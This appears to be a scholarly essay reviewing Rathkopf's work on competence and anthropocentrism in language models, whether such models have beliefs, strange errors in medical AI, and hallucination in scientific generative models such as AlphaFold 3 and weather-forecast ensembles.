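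**Limits on computation.** A model may also fail because it cannot do enough processing before it answers. The workshop version used an experiment in which models had to decide whether any three numbers in a set add up to zero. They were perfectly accurate when they could first produce filler, such as a row of dots, but did no better than a baseline when they had to answer at once. The filler contained no information about the problem, so it seems to have helped only by giving the models more steps of computation.

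The journal version calls such limits "test-time computational bottlenecks" and puts more weight on reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps. It also describes an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because something is too big. It favoured the wrong answer, "jars", after a few repetitions and the correct one, "glow sticks", after more. This may be the paper's clearest example, because the model, question and wording stayed the same.

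**Mechanistic interference** occurs when a model has learned a good method but another process inside it gets in the way. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied small models that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. They found that a model can form a general method for such sums and still do badly on new ones, because answers it memorised earlier interfere. Its performance improves once further training removes the memorised answers.

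### Can every failure be excused?

One worry about the paper is that it could let a defender of language models blame any failure on auxiliary factors, such as a poor prompt, too little time or the lack of a calculator. Claims about competence would then be impossible to refute.

Millière and Rathkopf have a partial answer. They treat both successes and failures as defeasible evidence, which further findings can overturn. They also say that whether a factor is auxiliary depends on the causal structure of the system. The cause of the failure has to lie outside the parts that explain the system's success. To test whether it does, they recommend combining careful behavioural experiments with mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal processes by which a model produces its output. A researcher could remove the supposed obstacle, see whether performance recovers, and then look inside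 the model for the method that the obstacle was suppressing.

Modular addition passes this test well, because researchers found the general method inside the model while its performance was still poor. The paper's example of analogy puzzles is less secure. In these puzzles, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, since the last letter moves forward two places. Models did well on such puzzles, but Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that they did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence against a general capacity for analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which the models of the time did poorly without a tool for running code. Mitchell objected that people don't need to count to solve it. Millière and Rathkopf answered that people still have to keep track of how many steps to take, but find this easy because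 they can look back at the alphabet.

That could explain the gap, as they say. But someone could argue that keeping track of positions is part of understanding these particular analogies, in which case the failure does count against the model. Looking inside the model would not settle this, because the disagreement is about what "analogical reasoning" includes. The definition of competence has the same problem, since it refers to "ideal conditions". Giving a student pen and paper seems fair, but giving them a worked solution does not, and a few examples in a prompt could be closer to either. So researchers can use the method to rule out many bad excuses, but only after they have agreed on what they are testing.

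### Competence that works differently

Type-II anthropocentrism, or mechanistic chauvinism, is the tendency to assume that if a model matches or exceeds average human performance by a different method, the difference shows that its solution is not general. Millière and Rathkopf reject this assumption, using addition as an example. A model that had learned a general procedure for adding would be competent even if no human adds that way, whereas a model that had only memorised a giant table of sums would not, because it could not deal with sums outside the table.

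Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to begin with human abilities, but not that humans are the right standard for judging models. One might object that they are, because human thought is the only undisputed example of thought that uses language, and the models learned from human text. In reply, Millière and Rathkopf borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's idea of an "investigative kind", which guides a search without setting necessary conditions for what researchers may find. They add that if we define an ability partly by its physical basis in the brain, no computer could have it, and whether a model has it would no longer be an empirical question. They therefore recommend comparing humans and models at the level of algorithms. In their view, researchers should revise their descriptions of the abilities as they learn more about the mechanisms, and may eventually need categories that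 apply to machines and not to people.

Interpretability researchers can sometimes decode a feature from a network that barely uses it, so they may see human concepts that play no part in how the network works. Brain decoding has the same weakness. A scan may show whether someone is watching an action film or a romantic comedy only because action films have more visual energy. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods that look inside models for states like beliefs are too fragile, and that interpretability needs a basis in behaviour. This argument counts against relying on mechanistic studies alone, but Millière and Rathkopf do not propose doing so.

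### Whether language models have beliefs

Rathkopf does not seem to have published a paper on whether language models have beliefs. The closest statement of his view is the abstract of *How Should We Talk about the Mental States of AI Models?* (Rathkopf, 2026), a talk listed for 20 May in the University of Potsdam's *Linguistic Lecture Series "AI & language" Summer Term 2026* (2026). In it, Rathkopf argues that psychological descriptions of language models can be literally true, but that many current uses of them are defective. People say that a model understands a question, refuses a request or tries to deceive. Critics call this anthropomorphic projection, and some call it irresponsible. Rathkopf replies that mental properties need not occur together as they do in humans, so a model can lack many of them and still have some.

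He thinks such descriptions mislead because ordinary psychological words carry assumptions about agency, stability, reciprocity and accountability that current systems do not support. He proposes "new construals", shared ways of saying which parts of the human picture apply to an AI system and which do not. His test case is deception. When we say that a person deceived us, we usually assume that they had a lasting aim and that we can hold them responsible. Under a construal for AI, saying that a model deceived us might mean only that its output was part of a strategy to mislead.

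The abstract does not mention belief, but the method in the anthropocentrism paper has implications for whether language models have beliefs. Under this method, researchers should not deny that a model has beliefs merely because it runs on silicon or contradicts itself on one badly designed test. They also should not conclude that it has beliefs merely because it talks as people do. They would first have to specify what belief requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

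In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel holds that what a system believes depends on its dispositions to behave, to have conscious experiences and to enter related cognitive states, not on its underlying architecture. Because it may remain unclear whether AI systems are conscious, he introduces "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. For a language model to believe* that Paris is the capital of France, it should consistently give that answer when asked, and frequently include the fact when it is relevant to other text it is writing.

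Neither Schwitzgebel nor Rathkopf treats human architecture as the standard, but they use evidence from inside a model differently. For Schwitzgebel, a mechanism matters only because it supports the right dispositions. Millière and Rathkopf tie competence to how general and flexible the system's computations are. The two approaches will often agree in practice, since a narrow method will eventually produce wrong answers. They could disagree about a model that has a general method but rarely gives the right answers. Millière and Rathkopf could call it competent, whereas on Schwitzgebel's view it would lack the belief*, unless unusual circumstances were interfering.

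Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations and dispositions to act. They find strong evidence of representations. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Researchers decode brain scans in much the same way. A probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence that models' outputs depend on their internal states.

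*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* finds the evidence on dispositions inconclusive. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they can form complex plans, but it is unclear whether their outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation. This matters even to representationalists, because a belief must play the right role in guiding behaviour. The paper's 2024 preprint asks whether internal representations can count as beliefs if they do not guide behaviour consistently across prompts.

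Rathkopf also names stability among the assumptions that current systems do not support. But the anthropocentrism paper gives a reason not to treat every inconsistency as evidence against belief. If a model's answer changes when it has time to reason instead of having to reply immediately, a computational bottleneck may explain the difference. It is much harder to say that the model believed either answer if an irrelevant rephrasing of the question caused the change and more computation does not help.

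## Errors made by artificial intelligence in medicine and science

Rathkopf has written two papers on the errors that can result when doctors and scientists form beliefs based on the outputs of AI systems. He wrote the first, which is mostly about medical diagnosis, with Bert Heinrichs, who leads Rathkopf's group at Jülich. They conclude that we will have to live with some errors that nobody can foresee. In the second, which he wrote alone, Rathkopf discusses generative models in science and is more optimistic about keeping errors out of scientists' conclusions.

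### What "trustworthy AI" could mean

Guidelines on AI ethics often make trustworthiness the main goal. The most influential come from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) objected that these guidelines never define trustworthiness and confuse trusting a technology with trusting the institutions that manage it. We can, for example, trust a prison system without trusting the prisoners. Rathkopf and Heinrichs asked what could make the technology itself trustworthy.

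Some philosophers think trust involves assuming goodwill. If you lend a friend your car, you assume they want to look after it. Others think trust is reciprocal, because people you trust become more willing to trust you. Neither idea fits current AI systems, which have no goodwill and do not trust anyone back.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has a theory that fits objects better, which describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, like that of a climber who stops thinking about the rope. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that this attitude would be negligent in anyone who decides how to use or regulate AI. Systems that sort people into categories can reinforce existing biases, for example, so someone has to keep checking them. Most other people might reasonably stop thinking about AI if regulators did their job well, but then they would be trusting the regulators.

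Finally, "trustworthy" might only mean reliable. On this reading, a system is trustworthy if its outputs give us good reasons for belief, and its error statistics measure how good those reasons are. Suppose an oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and an AI system in 990, and they disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. If reliability is all that matters, we should believe the AI.

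Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that counting errors is not enough. They borrow a thought experiment from Paul Humphreys, Rathkopf's doctoral supervisor, to whose memory they dedicated the paper. A man called Roger is nearly always right about which pictures show cubes, but he occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. This mistake would make us doubt that his other beliefs about cubes were well justified, even if his overall score stayed excellent. We can usually rely on error counts for human experts because we make similar mistakes ourselves and know roughly what they look like, but we have no such background knowledge about AI.

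The chemotherapy example is weak support for this argument. Eligibility is a yes-or-no question, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs themselves doubt that a wrong answer to such a question can be radically wrong. The AI makes a fifth as many mistakes as the oncologist, which seems a good reason to believe it. Their argument is stronger when a system has to choose among hundreds of diagnoses.

In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) defend trusting artefacts. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that an AI system's functions set standards for how it ought to work, just as a heart ought to pump blood. On their account, a system is trustworthy at a function to the extent that it is disposed to perform it when working normally in normal conditions. They add that people say they trust their cars, and that patients may lose out if they distrust systems that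 diagnose some cancers better than doctors do.

This account does not require goodwill or an unquestioning attitude. However, strange errors raise a problem about what counts as "normal conditions". If a scan with an invisible peculiarity counts as normal, trustworthiness again depends largely on how often the system works. If the scan counts as abnormal, a system could be fully trustworthy and still dangerous, because the doctor cannot tell which scans are normal.

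### Strange errors and blame

Rathkopf and Heinrichs define a strange error as one that results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and that would strike people as radically wrong if they knew the right answer. In the best-known example, researchers altered a picture of a panda almost invisibly, and a classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99% probability. Strange errors also occur without deliberate alteration. ImageNet-A, for example, is a collection of ordinary photographs that people chose because image classifiers get them badly wrong.

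In their medical example, Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine a system that has learned to identify hundreds of neurological problems from brain images. An inscrutable pattern in one patient's data leads it to diagnose meningitis when the patient has a brain tumour. A doctor could perhaps confuse the two as well, so this is a milder case than the hippopotamus example. They explain both errors the same way. People think of some categories, such as elephants and hippopotamuses, as close together, but a model may arrange them quite differently, so its second-best answer can be one that no person would have considered.

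The unpredictability of strange errors affects whom we can blame for them. People are normally culpable only if they knew the likely consequences of what they did or failed to find out when they should have. No inquiry would have revealed a particular strange error in advance. Rathkopf and Heinrichs apply this reasoning mainly to the engineers, but it would also excuse a clinician who relied on a well-tested system and could not have known that the system would make an error on a particular scan.

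Strange errors only partly excuse clinicians, who can know that such errors happen even if they cannot predict them. Clinicians should consider this when deciding how far to rely on a system, and may need to warn patients before asking for consent. Ordinary errors provide no such excuse. If a system often missed tumours in older patients and the hospital had never checked, the hospital would be at fault. Fault is even harder to assign because several organisations usually contribute to one medical system. Rathkopf and Heinrichs therefore recommend compensation that does not depend on establishing who was at fault, alongside continued efforts to hold bad actors liable.

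*In AI We Trust* (Ryan 2020) also rejects the goal of trustworthy AI, but for a different reason. It distinguishes three accounts of trust. The rational account treats trust as a prediction that someone will do something. The affective account adds that they act from goodwill, and the normative account adds that they have a commitment to us and are responsible for keeping it. AI satisfies only the rational account, which Ryan considers mere reliance, the kind we place in a lift that can disappoint us but not betray us.

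Ryan therefore has no objection in principle to relying on AI, whereas Rathkopf and Heinrichs also question how much reliance a good record justifies. They also differ on blame. Ryan worries that calling a system trustworthy diverts responsibility from the companies behind it, and insists that these companies remain responsible even when the system behaves in ways they did not design. Rathkopf and Heinrichs would excuse some of the companies' engineers. The two positions are compatible if a company can owe compensation for harm that none of its staff could have foreseen.

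Humphreys suggested limiting strange errors by using only models whose answers always fall within a set distance of the truth, with experts' judgements of similarity defining the distance. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that nobody can test every input, so nobody can be sure that a model meets this condition. They add that a strict limit might exclude the most accurate models in favour of less accurate ones that make familiar mistakes.

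They place more hope in a general theory of the patterns that cause strange errors, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner has called for. *The strangest error*, a reply on a workshop site of the Stuttgart computing centre HLRS, gives a reason to doubt that such a theory is possible. Any finite set of observations supports many generalisations. Every emerald seen so far has been green, but also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green until some future date and blue afterwards. A complete theory of strange errors would have to specify which generalisations should be learned, and philosophers have never agreed on a principle for that. This is a stronger objection to a complete theory than to a partial one, which could still be useful in a hospital.

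### Whether hallucination is inevitable

A generative model can go wrong in many more ways than the classifiers in the strange-error paper, because it produces a whole image, molecule or weather map instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Researchers call many of its plausible-looking errors hallucinations. Rathkopf posted a preprint on hallucination in scientific AI in April 2025 and revised it substantially in 2026. It does not seem to have appeared in a journal yet.

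One argument about information holds that hallucination is inevitable because a model learns from a finite sample but can produce an enormous range of outputs. For example, a black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels can take 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ forms, a number with 1,234 digits. A training set can cover only a tiny fraction of these possibilities, so the model has to fill in the rest from patterns it has extracted, and some of what it fills in will be wrong.

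Another argument is geometric. Real data often form clusters with empty space between them, while neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, which do not stop sharply at the edge of a cluster. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, showed a consequence of this in diffusion models. A diffusion model learns by removing noise that researchers have added to real examples. It then creates new examples by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps.

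In their simplest experiment, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The value 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest cluster, so it should practically never occur. Yet when they drew 100 million samples from the model, some fell between neighbouring clusters. This happened less often when they used more training data or moved the clusters further apart.

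They traced the problem to the score, which is the slope of the logarithm of the data's density. The model uses it to set the direction in which it moves a noisy sample. Between the clusters at 1 and 2, the correct score jumps from about −189 at 1.49, which moves a sample towards 1, to about +189 at 1.51, which moves it towards 2. The network learns a smoother version of this jump, so it can leave some samples in the gap.

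Image models have made the same kind of error. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on images that each contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and it generated some images with two of the same shape. Another model, trained on 5,000 pictures of hands, generated hands with extra fingers.

They define hallucinations by density:

H(q) = {x : q(x) ≤ ε}

Here q is the distribution of the real data and ε is zero or a tiny number. An output x is a hallucination if the real data would practically never include it. (Aithal and colleagues write < instead of ≤, but a density cannot be negative, so with ε at zero nothing would then count.)

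They also found that hallucinated samples usually fluctuated more in the last steps of denoising. A filter based on this removed over 95% of the hallucinations from the artificial datasets while keeping 96% of the good samples. If 100 samples in 10,000 were hallucinations, such a filter would miss about five and discard about 396 good samples. Losing those good samples would not matter much for pictures of triangles, but it could matter if some of them contained something new.

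### Discoveries and corrosive hallucinations

This is close to Rathkopf's objection to the density definition. Scientists want generative models to find things they have not seen before. If a model proposes a protein structure unlike any on record, it may have invented the structure or discovered it, and we cannot tell which from the structure's distance from the known data. Aithal and colleagues define q as the real distribution, so a genuine discovery should lie inside it. But scientists rarely know the real distribution and have to judge by the data they have.

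The definition also does not cover the opposite kind of error, in which a structure looks typical of proteins in general but is wrong for the protein in question.

Rathkopf uses the distinction between data and phenomena, which the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward introduced in 1988. Data are records, such as thermometer readings, that vary with the instrument and the person using it. Phenomena are the stable features of the world for which data are evidence, such as the melting point of lead. Rathkopf argues that what matters in science is whether an output misrepresents the phenomenon. A model could depart from its training data and still get the phenomenon right.

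In the 2025 version, he used the term "corrosive hallucination" for errors that are substantively misleading and hard to anticipate systematically. Both conditions are necessary, because an error that researchers know how to catch need not mislead them, and an unpredictable error may make no difference to any conclusion. The arguments from information and geometry may well show that models will always produce some false outputs, but not that corrosive hallucinations are inevitable.

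The 2026 version defines hallucination itself by three conditions. The output must misrepresent its target when read in the standard way. The misrepresentation must be unintended, unlike the frictionless surfaces that physicists assume to simplify a calculation. And the model must have introduced the error rather than inherited it from its training data or the user's input. Under this definition, a hallucination is still a hallucination after someone recognises it, just as an optical illusion remains an illusion after we know about it. The revision also shifts attention from the model to the "workflow", which includes both the model and the procedures for filtering or interpreting its outputs.

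### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules. Most proteins fold into a particular shape, but some contain disordered regions with no stable shape. According to Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, the model may generate plausible but false structure in these regions. It uses diffusion, which produces sharp local detail even where the network's predictions of atomic positions are uncertain, so a wrong answer can look as precise as a right one.

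To reduce hallucination, AlphaFold 3's developers added structures predicted by an older model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. The older model usually represents disordered regions as long, loose loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same. This "greatly reduced" hallucination but did not eliminate it.

Rathkopf takes this to show how knowledge of proteins can shape training. In his 2025 version he also mentioned training penalties for structures that break physical rules, but Abramson and colleagues say that AlphaFold 3 avoids these penalties, which AlphaFold 2 needed. In the revised version, Rathkopf relies on the borrowed structures instead and puts more weight on checks made after a structure is generated.

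A separate part of the network, the confidence head, learns to predict how far a structure will differ from the experimental one. The system generates several candidates and ranks them, partly by these predictions. The ranking also penalises structures in which atoms overlap and favours those that expose more of the protein to its surroundings, as loose regions do. The user receives the top-ranked structure with a confidence score, called pLDDT, for the neighbourhood of each atom. A biologist can then use the parts with high scores and treat the rest with caution.

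Rathkopf considers an objection, based on work by the philosopher Eamon Duede, that AI only suggests hypotheses and experiments test them. He replies that scientists need reasons to rely on a prediction before they test it. Zakharova gives this reply some support in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*. She notes that most AlphaFold predictions go untested and that researchers take them at face value in further modelling, for example to develop drugs, long before experiments are done. An inaccurate confidence score could therefore affect a lot of work before anyone noticed.

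There is good evidence that the confidence scores work for familiar proteins, but weaker evidence for unfamiliar ones. Abramson and colleagues found that confidence tracked accuracy well on recently published structures, but they did not exclude proteins related to those in the training data from this test. Rathkopf cites another test, in which low scores identified disordered regions in proteins absent from the training set. This is better evidence, but a protein absent from the training set can still closely resemble one in it.

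Artificial proteins are a harder test. *Structural bioinformatic studies of eight integral transmembrane NADPH oxidases* describes membrane proteins redesigned to repel water less than the natural versions. AlphaFold 3 gave most of them high confidence scores (pLDDT) but gave one a low score. The paper also cautions that pLDDT derives from training data. A high score might mean that the model has learned chemistry that still applies, or only that the redesigned protein resembles its natural original. Only experiments could determine which explanation is correct.

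### Weather forecasts

Rathkopf's second example in 2025 was GenCast, a Google DeepMind diffusion model that generates an ensemble of weather forecasts. Forecasters usually run many forecasts from slightly different starting points, because small differences in the atmosphere soon grow large. The spread of the results indicates how certain the forecast is. GenCast's training data incorporate theory, since the model learned from reconstructions of past weather that meteorologists make by combining observations with a physical model of the atmosphere.

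In *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon compared a year of GenCast forecasts with those of two conventional systems. They tracked kinetic energy at the height of the jet stream, where small errors grow quickly, and asked whether the usual measures of accuracy would detect a hallucination. As the title suggests, a forecast can do well on those measures while missing some of the physics.

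In the 2026 version Rathkopf replaced GenCast with SEEDS, which takes a few conventional forecasts and uses diffusion to generate many more, typically 512. No member of the ensemble claims to be what will happen, so it might seem that none could be false. Rathkopf answers that each should at least be possible. In a layer of air between two pressures p₁ and p₂, for example, the average temperature T fixes the thickness h:

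h = (R × T / g) × ln(p₁/p₂)

R is the gas constant for dry air and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Between 1,000 and 500 hectopascals, the layer is about 5,475 metres thick at 270 kelvin and about 5,270 metres thick at 260 kelvin. A forecast of 260 kelvin and 5,475 metres would be impossible, although each figure is ordinary on its own.

The developers of SEEDS could not check every member for such errors. Rathkopf thinks the ensemble can still be reliable, provided hallucinations are not too common and do not all err in the same way. Five bad members out of 512 can change the estimated chance of rain by at most about one percentage point. The developers also compare past forecasts with what happened, using measures such as the Brier score. This is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

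This defence is weakest for rare events, which are a main reason for wanting large ensembles. If a cyclone has a 1% chance of forming, about five in every 500 ensemble members should show it. Five additional hallucinated cyclones would double the estimate, and developers have few past cyclones to check it against.

Rathkopf accepts that past accuracy is evidence of future accuracy only where conditions are relevantly similar, and that scientists need background knowledge to judge this. Climate change makes that judgement difficult, because the climate of 2080 may be unlike anything in the record, even though next week's weather probably won't be. According to RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, the biggest problem with using AI to turn coarse climate projections into local ones is that the training data do not represent a warmer future.

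### Reliability, safety and knowledge

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that reliability is not enough for knowledge, even in familiar conditions, because a belief must also be "safe", meaning that it could not easily have been false. Suppose you believe that your lottery ticket has lost because the odds are so poor. You are almost certainly right, but you don't know, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. You would know if you had read the result in a respected newspaper. Similarly, a parachute that opens 99% of the time is unsafe if it nearly fails every time.

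Pritchard thinks that generative AI is like this parachute. It usually gives true answers, but it has learned to imitate good answers whether or not they are true, so it can easily produce false ones. He concludes that trusting it is not a way to gain knowledge. This inference is too quick, because some hallucinations do not show that every correct answer could easily have been false. A model that gives the same correct answer however we phrase the question looks more like a sound parachute.

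Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge with AI when they check the output or have independent support for it. Rathkopf's workflows provide much of that support, but he builds the checks into the process and does not require the user to know that they work. A chemist could learn a protein's shape from AlphaFold 3 without having read how its developers tested the confidence scores. Pritchard would presumably ask whether the chemist could easily have been misled.

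Rathkopf's emphasis also seems to have changed since 2023, when he and Heinrichs argued that a low error rate does not settle how justified we are in believing a system's output. His later account of hallucination is reliabilist: a belief's justification depends on how reliably the process behind it produces true beliefs. The two papers are compatible if that process includes checks for the kinds of error a model makes, not just a count of its errors. AlphaFold 3 has such checks because biologists already knew what disordered proteins are like. The system that misclassified a tumour as meningitis had no such checks because nobody knew which patterns in a scan would cause it to err.
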